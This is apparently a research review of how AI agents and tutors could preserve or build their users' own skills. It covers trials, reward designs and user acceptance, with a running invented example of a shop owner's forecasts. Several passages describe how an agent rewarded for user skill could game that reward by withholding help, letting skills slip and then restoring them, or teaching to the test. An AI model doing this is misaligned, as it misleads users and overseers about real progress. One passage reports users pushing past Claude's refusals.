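The main drawback of leaving a blank for the user to fill in is the wait. If an agent working overnight stops at a blank at 11 p.m., the job will still be unfinished in the morning. The agent could instead write a provisional answer, keep it hidden from the user, and use it to finish the job if they don't reply in time.

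Anthropic cautions that a style is an instruction that nothing enforces. Most helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a job don't receive the style, so the teaching covers less of the work as the main agent delegates more.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems accept small inefficiencies and deliberately give people some tasks that an AI would otherwise do. The system would track the progress of junior staff so that it could choose tasks at the edge of each person's ability.

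*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's views on delegating an activity depended partly on how much they valued doing it, and also on trust and money. It recommends letting users choose which parts of a job to keep. But the steps people enjoy may not be the ones they need to practise, so an agent should ask about both.

No one seems to have published a trial of the Learning style or anything very like it. Its support is indirect and comes from the earlier trials, where most of the developers and students who understood their code best had written all or most of it themselves. It is unknown whether writing five or ten lines would be enough to learn from.

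### Showing people what they have handed over

People often don't notice how much an AI is doing for them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling them would help, and compared this with rewarding them for doing more of the work.

In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems online and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each problem.

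Some of the people with the assistant also got feedback after each problem on how they had used it. This included a few sentences on what they had asked for, what that meant for their practice, and a suggestion for what to notice about their own understanding next time. A bar showed how much of the work the assistant had done. The feedback never told people to ask for less help.

Others earned points based on how much help they had asked for. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. One group got both the feedback and the points.

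| Practice condition | People | Problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that got feedback with the two that had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone asked for the complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. People with feedback averaged about 66 percent on the test, and people without it averaged about 60 percent.

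The evidence for the higher test scores is not strong. The improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.030), but the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, or no effect.

The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of asking for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38 percent) as with the assistant alone (39 percent). But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for another on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without it.

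The points made no significant difference to the use of complete answers or to test scores, but they reduced overall use of the assistant, even though asking for guidance used no points. So requiring points for some kinds of help can also discourage people from seeking useful help.

The feedback group scored 67 percent, very close to the 65 percent scored by people who had practised without AI. The feedback may have prevented a loss, but it didn't make the assistant better than ordinary practice. Any loss was small, since people with the assistant alone scored only 3 points below those without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with the assistant alone ever asked for a complete answer, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask put people off.

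A personal agent is a harder case, because it delivers the finished result unless someone tells it not to. But it has a full record of who did what, so it can give feedback with almost no extra work. Maier and colleagues imagine an assistant that tells a student it has just solved her fifth problem of one type that week, names the step she keeps leaving to it, and offers practice on that step. The shop owner's agent could tell her that it has estimated her customers' payments for four months in a row.

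Users who know about the problem won't always change their behavior. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment rarely reviewed the agent's code, despite believing that skipping the review would be "detrimental in the long run".

### Scheduling unaided practice

The oldest of the five ideas is for the agent to step aside at regular intervals so the user does the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that regulators in aviation and nuclear power encourage or require operators to have practiced recently. Official advice to American pilots is to do their extra hand-flying during quiet stretches of a flight, when a mistake matters less and there is time to correct it.

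*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates how different amounts of practice without AI affect workers' own ability. When a rule made the simulated workers do 10 percent of their tasks without AI, their ability settled 37 percent higher than it did without the rule. It settled 92 percent higher at 20 percent of tasks, or one day in a five-day week, and 232 percent higher at 40 percent.

These figures come from a model and depend on how fast the modellers assumed that skills fade and recover, so at most they show that a modest amount of practice could matter a lot. No trial seems to have put AI users on different practice schedules and tested them afterwards.

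Some work takes longer and may be worse when she does it unaided. For a daily task, working unaided one day in five is a serious burden. For a monthly forecast, the same rate means only two or three unaided forecasts a year. That is a small burden, but it may be too little practice to keep the skill. Unaided practice also lets the agent update its estimate of her skill.

### Six months with the shop owner's agent

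The five methods can work together. In this invented example, the shop owner's agent starts in November by asking which parts of forecasting she wants to be good at. She doesn't want to learn bookkeeping, so the agent still downloads the bank statements, matches payments to invoices, builds the table and adds it up. She does want to be able to estimate when customers will pay, how much stock to pay for, and which occasional bills are due, so the agent hands those estimates over to her.

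The table's last column is the agent's estimate of the probability that she has learned to remember occasional bills. The estimate starts at 0.30 and uses the same knowledge-tracing numbers as before, counting only her first answer each month.

| Month | What the agent does | What she does | Her time | Chance she has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | Explains October's forecast line by line, then asks for her estimates | Forgets the tax, and finds it after a question | 30 min | 0.15 |
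| December | Asks for her estimates, with fewer questions | Remembers the insurance | 25 min | 0.49 |
| January | Makes the whole forecast to meet a deadline | Reads it | 5 min | 0.49 |
| February | Asks for her estimates and questions only the stock | Remembers the accountant's fee | 25 min | 0.83 |
| March | Builds the table and gives no help | Forecasts alone, and remembers the licence renewal | 20 min | 0.96 |
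| April | Checks her draft | Drafts the forecast, including the tax | 15 min | 0.99 |

In November, the agent explains with a worked example because she is a beginner. It uses October as the example because it already knows how October turned out. After that, it explains only after she has made her own attempt.

Whenever the user makes an estimate, the agent asks for a short reason and saves it. Suppose she expects a café to pay $2,000 in November "because they always pay within 30 days", and the money arrives on December 12. The agent shows her the estimate, the reason and the actual payment date together, so she doesn't have to remember what she was thinking. By February, she allows six weeks for the café to pay.

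The agent reduces its help separately for each skill. After March it stops asking about occasional bills, because its estimate of that skill has passed 0.95. It keeps asking about stock because she still tends to order too much. One month's balance depends partly on luck, so the agent judges her customer and stock estimates over several months.

In January the bank wants a forecast by five o'clock before it will renew her overdraft. The agent makes the forecast at once without asking her anything, and marks the figures she would normally estimate herself. It doesn't count January as evidence of her skill, so its estimate of her skill stays at 0.49. Because she has seen the answers, it waits for a new month rather than asking her to redo January later. It then tells her that it made all three estimates in January. If February and March were urgent too, such notes would show her that she had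 stopped practising.

In March, the agent checks whether she can forecast without help. It still makes its own forecast to protect the shop, but keeps it hidden. If her forecast omits a bill large enough to overdraw the account, the agent tells her before she acts on the forecast and records a miss. Otherwise it says nothing until the end of the month, when it shows her both forecasts beside the real balance.

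She has spent two hours on this in six months, while reading six finished forecasts would have taken perhaps half an hour. From May, she might let the agent go back to making most forecasts and do one herself each quarter, preferably in a month with an awkward bill.

### What nobody has tested

No published trial seems to show that an agent doing real work for people has raised their unaided skill more than ordinary practice would have. In the best results so far, from the guardrailed tutor in Turkey, the explanation gate and the feedback on AI use, people ended up about as capable as those who had practised without AI. Only the explanation gate involved an AI that could put its work straight into the user's project.

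The few tests of agents built to teach at work don't change this. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people learned to use Claude Code from Claude Code itself. Their confidence in their skills rose from 2.97 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but they rated themselves, and the results include no comparison group. *Prompt Coach* (2026) reports a large effect among 15 developers who spent an hour with an agent that teaches people to write better instructions for AI, but doesn't yet compare the agent with ordinary ways of learning.

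The closest thing to a counterexample may come from driving. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes an assistant that shares control with learners and steers them towards situations where they can learn most, such as recovering after drifting wide on a bend. It reports that this can help prevent skills from fading while keeping performance high. However, sharing control of a car is very different from handing over a whole task, such as a month's accounts.

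A tie in learning could still be a good result for an agent. People with the explanation gate built a better application than those without AI and finished about 24 minutes sooner. If they really had learned as much, the agent would have saved them time without reducing what they learned. A fair comparison would also have to account for how they used the 24 minutes, since people who spent them on more practice might have learned more than those without AI.

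It is also unclear whether any of these methods keeps working over time. The participants in Maier and colleagues' study saw feedback on their AI use after each problem in a single sitting. The shop owner would see hers every month for years, and she may stop reading it.

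## How can an agent be trained to improve what its user can do alone?

Developers could include the user's unaided skill in the score that an agent is trained to raise. Researchers have done something like this for driving assistants and maths tutors, and in two small studies a driving assistant of this kind taught people more than ordinary assistance did. Nobody seems to have done it for a personal agent, mainly because that skill is slow and difficult to measure.

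Most of the designs described so far add instructions to a model whose training rewarded finished tasks and satisfied users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the finished forecast, asking the shop owner for her own estimate first takes time without raising the score. Liu and colleagues see the loss of skill as a neglected case of misalignment, a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need.

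### Adding skill to the score

The simplest remedy adds one term to the score:

score = task reward + *w* × expected change in unaided performance

The task reward is the quality of the result, minus penalties for things such as delay and use of the owner's time. The change in unaided performance is how much better or worse she would later do alone because of how the agent handled this step. It is an expected change, averaged over possible outcomes, because the agent can't know in advance whether she will learn anything from a question. The weight *w* is the number of points of task reward that one point of skill is worth.

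In this invented example, the agent has three ways to handle one month's estimates.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Change in her unaided score | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the estimates itself | 95 | −1 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| Asks for hers, then corrects them | 90 | +3 | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| Leaves them to her and checks nothing | 60 | +4 | 60 | 64 | 68 |

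The agent makes the forecast itself if the weight *w* is below 1.25, asks her first if *w* is between 1.25 and 30, and leaves her entirely alone if *w* is above 30. If the bank wanted the forecast by five o'clock, and waiting for her cut the task reward for asking from 90 to 50, the agent would ask only if *w* were above 11.25. With that deadline and a weight of 2, it would make the forecast itself immediately.

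One way to choose *w* is to count the later forecasts that she will make alone. If one point of skill improves ten of them by a point each, *w* should be about 10. If the agent will make every later forecast, the count is zero, and the weight depends on how much she wants to be able to do the work or check it. Each skill needs its own weight, and her weight for bookkeeping is zero.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a longer objective that adds up task quality and lasting gains in the user's capability, then subtracts safety risk, harmful dependence and cost. The user and the rules of the field determine the weight of each term. The separate penalty for dependence could count the same loss twice, since dependence usually shows up as worse unaided work. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly proposes critical thinking as one of several training rewards,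 and *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for a "developmental objective".

The hard part of using the formula is estimating the change in the user's unaided performance. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### Steering learners to where they can improve

*Proximal State Nudging* applies a formula of this kind to shared control, in which software blends a learner driver's steering, throttle and brake with those of an expert controller. It works in five steps:

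1. The researchers record novices driving both with and without the expert's help.
2. For each situation, such as a position on the track at a certain speed, they estimate how well novices do from there with help and subtract how well they do alone. They call the result learnability and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.
3. While a learner drives, the software generates several short routes ahead. It scores each one by giving half the weight to average learnability and half to the task reward, such as speed.
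4. It nudges the car along the best route, then repeats the calculation a little further on.
5. It gives less help where learnability is high. If the expert normally has 80 percent of the control and learnability is 0.75, the expert's share falls to 20 percent. Learners can tell what their own actions did only when the help is light.

Learnability is low where a novice already drives well alone or does badly even with help. On the racing track, it was highest around a tight turn near the end and depended heavily on speed.

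However, learnability measures how much help improves the result, which may be more than a learner would gain from practising those tasks. The measure also relies on the helper having limits. If an AI could make almost any forecast, learnability would be highest wherever the owner was weakest, including on work far beyond her. A version for office work would probably have to compare what she does alone with what she does after a hint.

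The researchers tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. In the racing study, 30 of them drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. During practice, a third used the new method, a third used ordinary shared control and a third had no help.

The new method improved unaided lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did, but practising alone improved them even more. People who practised alone did worse than the new method's group on smoothness and on following an expert's route, and they had at least about twice as many collisions during practice as either assisted group.

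The other 30 people learned to park between two cars. Those who used the new method improved most, but the differences were statistically strong mainly when people started from an angle they hadn't practised. In that case, people who used the new method gained more than seven times as much as those who used ordinary shared control. They also had significantly fewer practice collisions than people who practised alone, though people who used ordinary shared control had fewer still. The researchers fixed the task reward in this study, so learnability alone determined where each person started to park.

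Each group had only about ten people, and the experiment took an hour, so it did not test retention. The ratios of five and seven are large partly because ordinary shared control taught so little. Compared with practising alone, the method's clearest advantage was safety. For the shop owner, the equivalent would be learning about as much as she would alone, with fewer months of badly wrong forecasts.

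### Rewarding a tutor for its student's later success

Language-model tutors need a different method because nobody can list every situation that could come up in a conversation. Researchers let the tutor hold thousands of conversations and reward it when its student does well afterwards. The student is nearly always another language model.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor on 10,000 maths problems this way. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem again several times, and the reward was the share of tries it got right. Other models judged the conversation, and if any of them found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly, the reward fell by a fixed penalty. The size of this penalty controlled the tutor's behaviour:

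| Penalty | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Results at intermediate penalties were less clear-cut, but the conflict is evident. The student retried the same problem with the conversation still visible, so the easiest way to raise its score was to tell it the answer.

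In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to remove the conflict by changing the test. They give the student a new problem of the same kind and hide everything the tutor said. The student can reread only what it wrote itself, so the test comes much closer to measuring unaided performance.

Even with the new test, the smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations. This fell to 31 percent with a further rule that replaced the reward with a penalty whenever the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. The student's gain was almost the same in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 means solving every problem. Apparently the simulated student benefited about as much from copying a solution into its own replies as from working one out. People usually learn more from working one out, so the reward did not reflect a difference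 that matters a great deal for them.

The rewards also changed the tutor in ways that nobody had specified. In the largest version, the share of the tutor's moves that asked the student to justify an answer rose from 9 to 22 percent, while the share that asked the student to work independently fell to zero. Each training conversation covered one problem, but the benefit of letting a student work alone appears only over several. Training therefore removed fading, the gradual withdrawal of help that a skill-building agent most needs. An agent for the shop owner would need training episodes that last for many simulated months.

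Training may not be necessary for every good habit. Macina and colleagues' largest tutor scaffolded better than Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini models when all had a plain prompt. But when the prompt listed the scoring criteria, those larger models overtook it at pushing students to think rigorously and avoiding too much help. So instructions can improve a capable model's tutoring considerably, at least in one short conversation, while training makes the behaviour the default. Another AI model gave all the scores, and no human students took part.

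### Students who are not people

Both tutors were trained with the same simulated student, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B. It makes real mistakes, but it doesn't get bored, and it forgets everything between conversations. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on one simulator. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutoring they examined, 10 measured human learning and only one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material.

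Telling a stronger model to play a student doesn't solve the problem. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of real people's chess games, English essays and maths answers. When prompted with a chess player's history, GPT-5.4 predicted the player's actual move 23 percent of the time. Small models trained on many players and then on one individual did so 51 percent of the time.

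These simulated players also found the correct move 91 percent of the time after a hint. The researchers count this in the simulator's favour, but an AI wrote the hints and the real players never saw them, so the simulated players may be much easier to teach than the people they imitate.

Yang and colleagues then used their simulator to train a chess tutor. Competitive players judged 90.5 percent of its replies free of misleading errors, against 71.6 percent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 simulating the student. But only the first tutor's reward penalized wrong descriptions of the board, so the better simulator may not explain the difference. The simulator models one response to one hint and leaves out how people learn and forget over time.

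Reinforcement learning has also worked with real students, in the Taiwanese Python course whose students did better with personalized problems. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the next problem. Choosing a problem is a much smaller decision than choosing what to say in every message, and is probably easier to learn from a few hundred people.

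### Keeping the person's options open

*AvE* (2020), from a related line of research, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over their surroundings, which doesn't require measuring their skill or guessing what they want. Researchers call this control empowerment, and measure it by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. An action that anyone could predict carries little information about the future, so an assistant may as well do it for the person.

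In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned this into a way of training a coding assistant. They cut finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the code after each cut was. The assistant learned to write only the predictable part and then stop. In the version they tested on people, it was trained to stop before the probability of the whole suggestion fell below 1 in 16. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.36 after three and 0.036 after four, so the assistant writes three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

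Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one, and 78 percent said they preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one. The study shows that people can prefer an assistant that does less, but it didn't test what they could do afterwards without it.

An agent that stops at decisions should give people practice in making them, much as Claude Code's Learning style does. But empowerment measures what a person can achieve with the assistant present. The shop owner could gain many options from an agent that does all her forecasting, even while her own ability to forecast declines. To reward skill, empowerment would have to be calculated as if the agent were switched off.

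Keeping options open can also conflict with what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this as perhaps the main risk of the approach. For example, the owner chooses to have fewer options if she signs a ten-year lease on a second shop. In AvE's experiments, empowerment was not the best method when software could work out a person's goal accurately. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that increasing one person's control can reduce a bystander's.

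### Why skill is hard to reward

An agent can see whether a forecast was right, but it can only infer what its user could have done alone. Knowledge tracing can estimate this, but only roughly for a user who makes twelve forecasts a year.

Suppose asking her a certain question raises the score of her next unaided forecast by 1 point out of 100, while luck makes her scores vary from month to month by a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment would need about 3,500 forecasts with the question and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A company would have to combine data from thousands of users, and the average result may not apply to her.

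Even a clear improvement after six months wouldn't show which of several hundred messages had caused it. Adak and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff. Scoring each message gives quick feedback that a model can learn to exploit, while waiting for the later result is closer to measuring learning but gives a noisier signal. Testing also has a drawback, since the user must work without help for a month each time.

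### How an agent could earn the reward without teaching

An agent could withhold help to create practice. With *w* above 30 in the earlier example, it would let the owner's forecast go out unchecked, whether or not there was a tax bill. A developer could prevent this with a rule similar to Macina and colleagues', under which the agent would get no credit for learning in any month when the forecast missed a bill large enough to overdraw the account.

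Withholding advice may sometimes improve a user's decisions as well as their skills. *When not to help* (2025) simulated a person who pays less attention when advice is constant and often redundant. The person made the correct decision 91 percent of the time when the AI kept quiet in familiar situations, compared with 85 percent when it always advised and 77 percent when it never did. This result depends on the assumption about attention. A user may also realize that an algorithm is choosing what to show them, a case that *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) leaves for future research. Whether the user agreed to have advice withheld is a separate problem.

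An agent rewarded for improving its user's skills can get a higher reward by letting them slip and then restoring them. Macina and colleagues divide each gain by the room left for improvement, but don't divide losses. If a student fell from 60 to 50 percent and then climbed back, the reward would be −0.10 for the fall and 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 for the recovery, a net reward of 0.10 for no progress. Their tutor can't exploit this, because they measure the student's starting level before any conversation. An agent that worked with one person for years could exploit it, unless its developers always compared her with the same starting point.

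Finally, an agent may teach to the test. If the test covers only occasional bills, the agent has no reason to spend time on late-paying customers. When Macina and colleagues tested their smallest tutor's student on a new problem, an automatic scorer preferred the tutor's replies to a human teacher's 78 percent of the time. When they tested the student on the practice problem instead, the figure fell to 56 percent. The tests for a personal agent should therefore vary, and somebody other than the agent should write them.

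### What benchmarks reward

Most benchmarks for agents measure whether they complete tasks, so a company that improves its agent's teaching will see little improvement in its scores. Some benchmarks would lower the score of an agent that teaches. In their simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues give a correct program a lower score the more text the programmer had to read or write, and writing counts five times as much as reading. A correct program that needed 200 tokens (short pieces of text) from the programmer would score about 0.90, and one that needed none would score 1. This makes sense as a measure of saved effort, but an agent that left a few lines for the programmer to practice on would score lower.

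Xu and colleagues want evaluations of personalized agents to measure long-term effectiveness, adaptability and user satisfaction as well as correctness. Measuring unaided skill too would mean testing the same people without the agent weeks or months later, which is far slower than checking whether a program runs.

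## Will people accept an agent that makes them do some of the work?

Many people would probably accept such an agent for skills they want to learn, when they aren't in a hurry. In surveys, learners often say they want help that leaves some of the thinking to them. But many let an AI do the whole job when it offers, and people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them think. No one seems to have studied how long adults would put up with a personal agent that teaches, so the evidence comes from tutors, chatbots and software that gives advice.

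### What people say they want

*Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 90 students and 50 educators on whether an AI programming assistant should respond directly, for instance with a solution, or indirectly, for instance with hints. Among the students, 68 percent preferred direct help, while 62 percent of the educators preferred indirect help.

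Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 330 pupils at three Chinese secondary schools what an AI tutor should do when they get stuck on a maths problem. About 66 percent wanted hints so they could keep thinking, and only 3 percent wanted the correct answer. In written comments, 55 percent said a tutor should never give the answer directly.

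Both results can be true because the two surveys offered different choices. The pupils could pick a hint, which is quick to read and helps them continue. For the programming students, indirect help also included Socratic questions and outlines of a program in ordinary language, the two kinds they liked least. They much preferred example code and step-by-step plans. Learners in both surveys seem to have wanted something concrete that they could use at once.

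People can also want one kind of help when they are trying to learn and another when they are trying to finish a task. The programming students ranked asking an AI to write code as the least educational kind of request, yet most of them still wanted direct help. Ma and colleagues suggest deadlines as one reason, but they didn't test this.

The respondents also differed. More than half of the programming students had been programming for six months or less, so many of them may have needed a lot of help. The Chinese pupils received the survey through their teachers, so some may have given the answer they thought a good pupil should give, even though it was anonymous.

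Li and colleagues also asked what a tutor should do if it could detect that a pupil was stuck. About 52 percent wanted small hints first and more help only if they needed it, which is close to contingent help. Another 24 percent wanted help only when they asked, 20 percent welcomed unrequested reminders or help, and only 3 percent wanted the tutor never to step in. Going by these answers, the shop owner's agent would have been popular with these pupils.

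### What people do

People make less effort than these answers suggest. Most pupils in Tennessee ignored Khanmigo, and the students who built web pages preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less when they used it.

Learners also find ways around tools that hold back answers. Twenty years ago, pupils clicked through the hints in Cognitive Tutors until they reached the solution. Some programmers using Hou and colleagues' tutor answered its questions by writing that everything was fine. Ma and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that students who find guidance too slow may switch to a more direct tool or ask for the complete answer.

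Adults push against limits as well. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found that when Claude refused a request, some users tried to get past the refusal by invoking urgency, emotional stakes or their own authority. The study covered refusals of all kinds, so it doesn't show how people respond to a tutor that withholds an answer. But the user of a personal agent doesn't need such tactics, because she can tell the agent to finish the job and, if it won't, open an ordinary chatbot instead.

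Shao and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, also measured how often an AI teaches people. It covers 249,834 conversations with Claude on its website in April and May. An automated system classified the conversations, so the researchers never saw them. In 70 percent, the user was trying to learn or understand something, and Claude taught in 67 percent of those, or about 47 percent of all the conversations.

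This figure overstates how often people ask an AI to teach them, because a request for a single piece of information could count as learning. Claude also rarely made people work for the answer. It mostly mixed several methods, demonstrated the steps or explained. Socratic questioning was its main method in fewer than 9 percent of the conversations in which it taught. Millions of people evidently accept explanations from an AI, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept being asked to try first.

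Users also put the least effort into the tasks most like the shop owner's forecast. When people wanted a spreadsheet, Claude did the work alone or with minimal human input in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 18 percent overall.

Across 19 countries, Claude taught about equally often regardless of how the country scored on an index of government readiness for AI. But people in the higher-scoring countries more often asked questions to understand what Claude had given them, and less often used it unchanged. The reason is unclear, because there were only 19 countries and no record of who the users were. Still, the difference suggests that offering people teaching isn't enough to make them use it.

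The classifications are also uncertain. The researchers refined their instructions to the system until it agreed with their own labels, but they checked only ten conversations per category from another collection. They also left out Claude's agent products, and people who hand a whole job to an agent may be less interested in learning how to do it than people who chat about it.

### When learning feels like failing

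Some of the resistance may come from people misjudging what learning feels like. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics at Harvard. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a polished lecture or to a class in which they tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. Both classes used the same material and handouts, and the students swapped methods for the next topic.

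Students scored roughly half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but they felt that they had learned less, by about the same margin. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the subject seem easy. When an instructor explained this early in a later course, most students said it helped them see active classes more favourably. This evidence is self-reported, but an agent could easily give the same explanation.

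Advice from an AI produces a similar conflict. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with or without an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

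People who had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it followed its wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more on average. If the same is true of teaching agents, the people who benefit most may be those who would have kept thinking anyway. The experiment measured decisions made with the AI present, so it doesn't show whether anyone got better at deciding without it.

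People sometimes like one tool but notice that they learned from another. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), 41 university instructors and teaching assistants discussed a problem in their own teaching for ten minutes with each of two chatbots. One asked short reflective questions, while the other, which the researchers call the narrative version, gave long lists of suggestions and examples.

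| | Chatbot that asked questions | Chatbot that gave suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors who preferred it | 13 | 21 |
| Instructors who credited it with what they learned | 18 | 13 |
| Average messages from the instructor | 10 | 4 |
| Average words from the chatbot | 447 | 1,836 |

Only 39 percent gave the same answer to both questions. One instructor said of the chatbot that asked questions, "I just want it to give me the solution." But the instructors judged their own learning, and nobody tested it. The chatbot that asked questions also ran on an older, weaker model than the other, so some of the preference may have been for the better model.

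Instructors with three or more years of experience clearly found the suggestions more useful to act on, while newer instructors had no consistent preference. This fits the expertise reversal effect. Someone who has taught for ten years may need an idea rather than a conversation about her reasons.

Preferring direct help isn't always a mistake. In Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues' *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), 20 graduate students wrote maths problems and revised them with help from GPT-4o. In some sessions it asked two guiding questions, and in others it offered two rewritten versions. The problems improved more with the rewritten versions, and the revisions took less time. The study didn't measure learning, but someone who only needs a good maths problem quickly would be right to choose the rewritten versions.

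Effort doesn't always put people off. In the fence experiment, people found Socratic tutoring less frustrating than reading an explanation, even though it took them nearly twice as long. But none of them could have the AI solve the problem for them, so people may mind effort mostly when they can see an easier way.

### What might make people more patient

Designers often assume that people will tolerate an agent's teaching under five conditions, but the evidence for these is uneven.

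| Condition | Evidence that it raises tolerance |
|---|---|
| The user can switch the teaching off | Indirect. In Ma and colleagues' survey, students and educators most often wanted the instructor to set a limit on help and the student to choose within it. Very few wanted the software to decide. |
| The user wants the skill | Indirect. People's views on delegating an activity depend partly on how much they value doing it. |
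| There is no deadline | Weak. Some of the instructors in Chen and colleagues' study who wanted quick answers found the questions frustrating, but nobody varied the time available. |
| The user can see her progress | None directly. In the fractions experiment, points for using less help didn't improve learning. |
| Little is at stake | None, and some evidence points the other way. |

People seem to give an AI more attention when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues found that conversations about the most serious tasks, such as legal filings, were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones. Users mainly asked for explanations in 21 percent of conversations about the most serious tasks, compared with 11 percent for tasks one level less serious. But they were checking the AI's work rather than practising, and serious tasks are a bad place for beginners to make mistakes. The shop owner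 might be more willing to discuss the forecast she has to show the bank than an ordinary one, but it would be safer for her to practise on the ordinary one.

The best-supported condition for acceptance, which the usual list omits, is that people expect the help to adapt to their needs. In Li and colleagues' survey, pupils with this expectation were most willing to accept help based on how they were working, and those who expected it to be annoying were less willing. So an agent that asks its user about the tax after she has remembered it five times will probably annoy her, though she might have welcomed the same question in her first month. The survey was about imagined tutors, and researchers still need to observe what people do with real ones.

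An agent that adapts to its user has to keep a record of the user's mistakes, and some people may object to that. About three-quarters of the pupils would let a tutor use their working and their common mistakes, but only 35 percent would let it track whether they were paying attention. Adults may feel differently, especially if their employer could see the record. The shop owner's agent needs only her estimates and the real figures, so it doesn't have to track her attention.

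### Why companies build agents that ask for nothing

An agent that teaches has to compete with agents that don't. Over six months, the shop owner's teaching agent took about 90 minutes more of her time than finished forecasts would have. She notices the extra time straight away, but the benefit comes later, perhaps in a month when the agent leaves out a bill and she catches it. If the agent never leaves one out, she may never see a benefit.

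User ratings make this worse. Training an agent on ratings like those Buçinca and colleagues collected would have removed the designs that worked best. Deslauriers and colleagues warn of the same danger in universities, where judging teachers by how much students feel they have learned could reward worse teaching. A company can make its users dependent without intending to, simply by keeping the version they like more.

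A company also has little to gain from proving that its agent teaches. It would have to test users months later without the agent, and competitors could still advertise that theirs saves more time. A subscriber who can do her own forecasts has less reason to keep paying. These are arguments from incentives, though, and there seems to be no public evidence that a company has dropped a teaching feature because it reduced use of its product.

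Users' time and attention are probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of running such an agent, since the chatbot that asked the instructors questions wrote about a quarter as many words as the other one.

The incentives are different when the buyer wants the user to learn. Schools and universities pay for tutors that withhold answers, and an employer might pay for an agent that trains new staff. Individuals also pay for effort when they want it, as with gyms and language lessons. Teaching may therefore sell best as an option people choose for one or two skills. It would be much harder to sell as the standard behaviour of an agent that also books flights and answers email.

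OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already built teaching modes for their chatbots, but users have to turn them on. Keeping these modes optional makes sense commercially. It may also be right, depending on who should decide which skills a person keeps.

### Teaching only when asked

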